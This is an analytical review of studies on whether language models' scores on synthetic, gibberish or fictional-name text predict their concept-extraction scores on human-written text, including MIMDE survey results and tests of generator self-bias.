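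The models saw two terms with their definitions and had to decide whether one was a kind of the other. Their F1 scores for sweets were:

| Model | English | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.940 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4 | 0.945 | 0.566 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.750 | 0.444 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.598 | 0.574 |

GPT-3.5's recall on the gibberish version, averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases, was 0.54, barely better than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models relied on previously learned word meanings and did not reason consistently from the definitions.

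The drop may exaggerate this reliance. Some pairs are related only through a third term (a macaron is a food because it is a confection), but the prompt defined only the two terms in the pair. A model can supply the missing link from general knowledge when the words are English, but there is often no way to infer it when they are gibberish. Still, the definitions must contain a good deal of usable information. After training on half of the gibberish terms for sweets, the small model Zephyr-7B improved from 0.50 to 0.80 on the remaining pairs. The same training in English raised its score to 0.90.

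These models are old, and newer ones may handle gibberish better. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports evidence that models can grasp meaning in invented languages. But it also finds that models need more computation to produce text with unfamiliar combinations of word pieces than to produce other text of the same length. A low score on gibberish may therefore partly reflect the strangeness of the text.

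Fictional names in ordinary English avoid most of this difficulty. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, invented 600 government agencies, crimes and natural disasters to test whether models ignore unreliable sources. One agency, the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services, has an annual budget of $11 billion in a text styled as an encyclopedia article and $9.5 billion in one styled as fan fiction. Because the agency does not exist, a model that gives either figure almost certainly took it from the documents.

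Gu and colleagues tested whether fictional names make documents harder to understand. They made two versions of each document, one with real names and one with invented names. For example, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Without the documents, six models had an average F1 of about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on questions with invented names. When the models received the relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

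Xu and colleagues also swap real names for fictional ones and count how many answers change. This count can reveal changes that partly cancel out in the accuracy score. If eight answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and six go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points, although 14 answers have changed. A tester could do the same with the names of people and places in a set of letters, since changing them should not affect the concepts. Some answers may change between runs anyway, so the tester should also repeat the test with the original names.

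Both approaches have limits for testing concept extraction. Fictional names hide facts, but a letter about a fictional agency's budget is still about government spending, and a model could guess that theme. Gibberish hides the idea, but a made-up word has no synonyms. If the planted concept is "the town should buy more twiglomptoroas", every letter has to repeat the word or its definition, and a simple word count could find it.

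Unusual claims in ordinary words are a reasonable compromise. For example, residents could argue in many ways that the library should lend bicycle pumps, and few models would predict this claim without reading the letters. However, unusual claims may be easier to notice than ordinary ones, and replies to a real consultation are mostly predictable complaints. A corpus containing only unusual claims would not show whether a model can tell which predictable complaints residents actually made. Planting obvious concepts at random, with decoys, tests this while keeping the subject matter realistic.

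## Whether scores on synthetic text predict scores on human text

A synthetic corpus can be new, correctly labelled and fairly scored, and still be a poor guide to how a model will handle letters that residents wrote. Running the same models on both kinds of text tests this directly. The models may rank in the same order on both, and their scores may also be similar, so that a model scoring 0.8 on synthetic text scores about 0.8 on human text. A matching ranking is enough for choosing between models, but deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires similar scores.

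### Five survey questions, answered by people and by models

Francis and colleagues made this comparison for concept extraction in their MIMDE study. They wrote five questions in the style of a government consultation:

- Should drivers have to switch off their phones before setting off?
- Would a ban on pavement parking help or harm accessibility?
- What should the speed limit be in built-up areas?
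- What is your experience of mobile internet in the UK?
- Should the voting age be 16, 18 or 21?

More than 1,000 people chose a multiple-choice answer to each question and explained it in their own words. After three pilot surveys, the researchers listed the concepts they expected, then updated the list after reviewing a random sample of 200 answers to each question. Three annotators labelled each answer, and a concept counted as present if at least two of them chose it.

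GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B wrote the synthetic answers. Each prompt contained a randomly selected multiple-choice option, one to three concepts from the human answers, a persona (a character trait, a sex and an age group) and three human answers as examples. The synthetic set cost £443, compared with £7,772 for the human set, but its concepts and examples came from the human answers. Someone building a corpus on a new subject would have neither, and the resulting text might be less like what people write.

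Twenty models then listed the concepts in each set and assigned them to individual answers, with GPT-4 as the matcher. The averages and correlations across the 20 models were:

| Task and measure | Human text | Synthetic text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, recall | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.88 |
| Listing, F1 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Assigning, recall | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.33 to 0.54 |
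| Assigning, F1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.44 to 0.44 |

The intervals come from a standard method: converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converting the results back to correlations. They are probably too narrow, because the method treats the 20 models as independent, but the models came from only six developers.

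A correlation r is easier to interpret as the chance that two models rank in the same order on both datasets. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. It is 75% for listing recall, with a range of 63% to 84% across the interval, and 54% for assigning recall, barely above the 50% expected from random ordering.

### How far the ranking for listing can be trusted

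The F1 correlation depends on a few very weak models, although at 0.80 it is higher than the recall correlation. Three of the 20 models had F1 scores of 0.56 or less on human text and also did badly on synthetic text. The other 17 scored between 0.62 and 0.72 on human text, and the correlation among them, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.06. F1 on synthetic text could therefore be used to identify a poor extractor, but not to rank the reasonable ones.

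Recall holds up better. Among the same 17 models its correlation is about 0.72. (For all 20, the published scores give 0.80, somewhat more than the 0.71 that Francis and colleagues report.)

Choosing a model by its synthetic score would have led to modestly lower scores on human text. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest recall on synthetic text, 0.93, but its recall on human text was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Command R+. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest F1 on synthetic text, but its F1 on human text was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4.

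Some of the agreement in recall may come from guessing rather than from reading the text. Both datasets used the same questions, and both answer keys came from the human answers, so a model that returns a long list of plausible reasons for changing the voting age would have high recall on both. Running the models on the questions alone would show how much of the correlation comes from guessing. Scores on a synthetic corpus might be less predictive if its subject differed from that of the human text.

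Recall on the synthetic answers overestimated recall on the human answers for all 20 models, by between 0.10 and 0.28. Francis and colleagues suggest that controlled prompts led to more consistent wording than people use. Choosing the concepts at random may also have raised recall on the synthetic answers, because it made all the concepts for a question about equally common. People's reasons are rarely so evenly spread, so the human answers probably contained more rare concepts, which are easy to miss.

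Subtracting the average gain of 0.18 from each model's recall on synthetic text would bring it within about 0.1 of the model's recall on human text. But calculating that correction requires results on human text, and the correction might be different for another corpus.

### Why assigning concepts was harder on synthetic text

Francis and colleagues expected the tailored synthetic answers to be easier, but 18 of the 20 models had lower recall when assigning concepts to them than to human answers. The exceptions were Mistral Large and Phi-3.5-mini, which had very low recall on human text. Francis and colleagues give three possible reasons for the lower recall: the synthetic answers were longer, they contained 2.0 concepts on average instead of 1.3, and nobody checked that they contained the concepts specified in the generators' prompts.

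By a rough calculation, these explanations could account for most of the fall. Suppose a model assigns one concept to every answer and is always right. It finds 1/1.3 = 77% of the labels in the human answers, but only 1/2 = 50% in the synthetic ones. If recall falls in the same proportion for a model that scores 0.31 on human text, it will score 0.31 × 50/77 = 0.20 on synthetic text. GPT-5.2 found no support for 23% of the planted concepts in the synthetic course reviews from Aperstein and Apartsin. If the same share is missing here, recall falls further to 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.15, close to the observed 0.14.

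The close match is partly luck, since the omission rate comes from another corpus and models can assign several concepts to an answer. The models also listed more of the concepts in the synthetic set, which should have raised their recall when assigning concepts. Still, the calculation suggests that the low scores reflect the corpus as much as the models.

The prompts may have encouraged omissions. If the program drew the multiple-choice answer and the concepts independently, a prompt could have required a generator to argue for keeping the voting age at 18 and also give a reason to lower it. Leaving out that reason would be a natural way to keep the answer coherent.

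Some models may also have scored poorly because their output was incomplete rather than because they misunderstood the text. Phi-3-small had a recall of 0.01 and a precision of 0.92 on the synthetic answers, so it apparently assigned hardly any concepts. Mistral Large showed a similar pattern on the human answers, with a recall of 0.10 and a precision of 0.86. A model that stopped partway through a long list of answers would get such scores even if it understood them well. A few such failures, on different datasets for different models, could hide a real correlation between scores on synthetic and human text.

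The near-zero correlation is therefore good evidence that this synthetic set is a poor substitute for the human one, but weaker evidence about synthetic text in general. Checking the labels, matching the number of concepts per answer and processing one answer at a time would remove the most obvious differences.

### Ranking and level in other tasks

Correct labels do not guarantee a realistic level of difficulty. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests the implications of negated statements, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared the new material with the originals, and in most comparisons they rated it at least as good at following the guidelines. The researchers used only questions that had passed a validity check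 and on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. The models' scores (accuracy for CondaQA, word-level F1 for DROP) were:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
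| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version than on the human-written one, but their order stayed the same. On CondaQA the scores rose less, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first. A smaller change in scores therefore doesn't guarantee that synthetic text will rank the models as human text does.

Gill and colleagues attribute the synthetic questions' lower difficulty to systematic patterns or a lack of creativity. Human writers interpreted the guidelines more loosely and added their own touches, which made some of their questions harder but also made them look less correct. The prompts also split the writing into small steps with automatic checks, and Gill and colleagues wonder whether this made the synthetic questions more valid but easier. Someone building a corpus with planted concepts runs the same risk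 if they discard every document that a checking model flags as unclear.

The type of task matters too. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models write synthetic versions of six datasets, and then tested all six models on both versions. The tasks were to identify the intent behind a request, to rate how similar two sentences are, and to find names in a text and classify them. The results, averaged over the six generators, were:

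| Dataset | Rank correlation | Typical gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: SNIPS (7 intents) | 0.94 | Under 0.07 |
| Intent: ATIS (17 intents) | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Similarity: headlines | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Similarity: tweets and news | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Names: literature | 0.77 | Under 0.07 |
| Names: politics | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference that Maheshwari and colleagues report. They conclude that synthetic data predicts the ranking of models better than their scores, but for finding names in literature it predicted the scores accurately and the ranking less well. Finding names is the closest of these tasks to concept extraction, because a text can contain several answers. When partly correct names also earned credit, the rank correlation on politics was only 0.20. All these correlations are rough because they are based on six models, and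 swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

Synthetic text may also be better for comparing versions of one system than for comparing models. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions. When the researchers varied only the retrieval, such as the number of passages, the four versions ranked mostly the same on synthetic and human questions. The average Kendall correlation was 0.84 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. When they varied the answering model instead, the rankings often disagreed and some were reversed.

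Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes: the synthetic questions were often more specific than the real ones, and their style may have favoured some models. With only four versions, one reversed pair lowers the Kendall correlation from 1 to 0.67, so the contrast is suggestive but imprecise. For concept extraction, the contrast suggests using synthetic letters to tune a prompt or the number of documents per request, and human letters to choose the model.

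Basch and colleagues also used synthetic text only to shortlist methods. They compared methods for linking related sentences on synthetic documents, then tested the best ones on natural documents, where people judged the suggested links. People approved 73% of the links from the chosen combination of a search method and a language model, more than double the rate for strong search methods alone. The shortlist therefore led to a good method, but the study didn't test whether methods that did badly on synthetic documents would have done better on natural ones.

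Scores on some synthetic tests are close to scores on human text. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares five models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases in which business documents contradict each other. The models' accuracy at recognising the conflict was 3.8 percentage points lower on the synthetic cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. *EnterpriseRAG* treats the natural and synthetic results as equivalent because the 95% intervals lie within 20 points either way. That margin allows for a difference large enough to matter to most users, and 27 natural cases are too few to support a much narrower one.

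### Whether models do better on their own text

If a model finds concepts more easily in text that it wrote, a synthetic corpus will favour its generator. A simple comparison of scores cannot show this, because one generator's corpus may be easier for everybody. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore introduced the bias factor, which compares a model with the average twice:

1. On the model's own data, subtract the average score of all the models from its score.
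2. Do the same on each other model's data, and average the results.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on its own data, where the average is 0.80, and is 0.04 above average on data from other models. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. A positive value means that it does relatively better on its own data. The averages over the six datasets were:

| Model | Bias factor |
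|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.04 |

The paper gives the average for Llama 3 70B as −0.095, but this is the sum of its six values. Only the Mixtral pair fits Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not. The smaller Llama model did worse on its own data than the larger one, and GPT-4o had a slightly higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini. The Mixtral result also depends heavily on one dataset. Without the similarity ratings of tweets and news, the average for Mixtral 8x7B falls to 0.03.

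A later paper, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), separates the advantage a model gets from writing a test from the advantage it gets from scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for translation, and the researchers ranked the models' translations from first to third. When an independent program judged the translations, the effect of writing the test depended on the language of the text. For texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, the models ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on their own tests than on the others'. For English texts, the effect was close to zero for all three. The advantage grew when each model also judged the translations into English.

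Xu and colleagues attribute the writing advantage to repetition. In the less familiar languages, each model repeated its own stock patterns. The advantage was smaller when they used only the 50 most varied of 200 texts. An English corpus probably gives its generator little advantage, but some could return if the documents all open with the same definition of politics.

Wrong labels can distort scores more than the style of the text does. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote test questions and supplied the answers. Compared with human-written tests, the models' own tests inflated their scores relative to the average model by about 10% in mathematics and 6% in language. The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. Using a model's answers as the key to human-written questions inflated that model's mathematics score by 0.092, while having the model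 reword the questions inflated it by only 0.021. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer.

Planting concepts avoids much of this problem because the builder chooses the label before the model writes the text. The problem can return if the same model also checks the labels and the builder discards any text in which it doesn't detect the planted concept.

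Search tests show a similar difference between using a model to write queries and using it to judge results. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared human and synthetic queries, with both people and GPT-4 judging the results. In its statistical model, using GPT-4 to write a query raised scores by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using GPT-4 as the judge raised them by 0.21. Systems based on GPT benefited somewhat more than others, but the overall system rankings agreed moderately to strongly with those from human queries and judgements.

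The MIMDE results allow a rough test of the same effect for concept extraction, because the four models that generated the synthetic text were also among the 20 tested. Their recall for listing concepts was about 0.2 higher on synthetic text than on human text, compared with 0.17 higher for the other 16 models. Any advantage for the generators was therefore small, although each wrote only part of the corpus, which would dilute it.

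### Necessary but not sufficient

According to Roig, a system that cannot extract known facts from synthetic documents "will fail on real documents", but success on RIKER, the test built from database records and templates, does not guarantee success on real ones. If so, a synthetic test would be useful for ruling models out, even if it could not show which ones to trust.

Llama 3.1 405B found 93% of the concepts in the synthetic answers and 72% of those in the human answers, so a high score on synthetic text does not guarantee an equally high score on human text.

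If success on synthetic text is necessary for success on human text, no model should do well on human text and badly on synthetic text. The MIMDE results for listing concepts fit this, since all 20 models had higher recall on the synthetic answers. But when assigning concepts, Phi-3-small had the joint second-highest recall on human text, 0.42, and the lowest on synthetic text, 0.01. Screening models on the synthetic answers would have rejected one of the better ones. Similarly, on the gibberish dictionary from Mai and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did very well on the English definitions and badly on the gibberish ones.

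Neither result refutes the claim for RIKER itself. Its templates guarantee that the stated facts are in the documents, its wording is plain and its scoring needs no matcher. A model that cannot find the rent in a RIKER lease will probably have trouble with a real lease, which is likely to be longer and less regular. But this argument works only if the synthetic task is easier than the real one, which may not be true of RIKER's harder questions. A model that makes a mistake adding up 60 rents could still be reliable for someone who asks about one lease at a time.

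A low score on synthetic text suggests that a model will also do poorly on human text only if the planted concepts are really in the documents and the synthetic task is no harder than the intended use. Difficulty here includes document length, the number of concepts per document and the amount of output the model has to produce. People can help to check both conditions by assigning concepts to a sample of synthetic and human documents. If they match the answer key equally well on both, a model's low synthetic score is a good reason to doubt the model. If they also do worse on the synthetic documents, the corpus is probably at fault.
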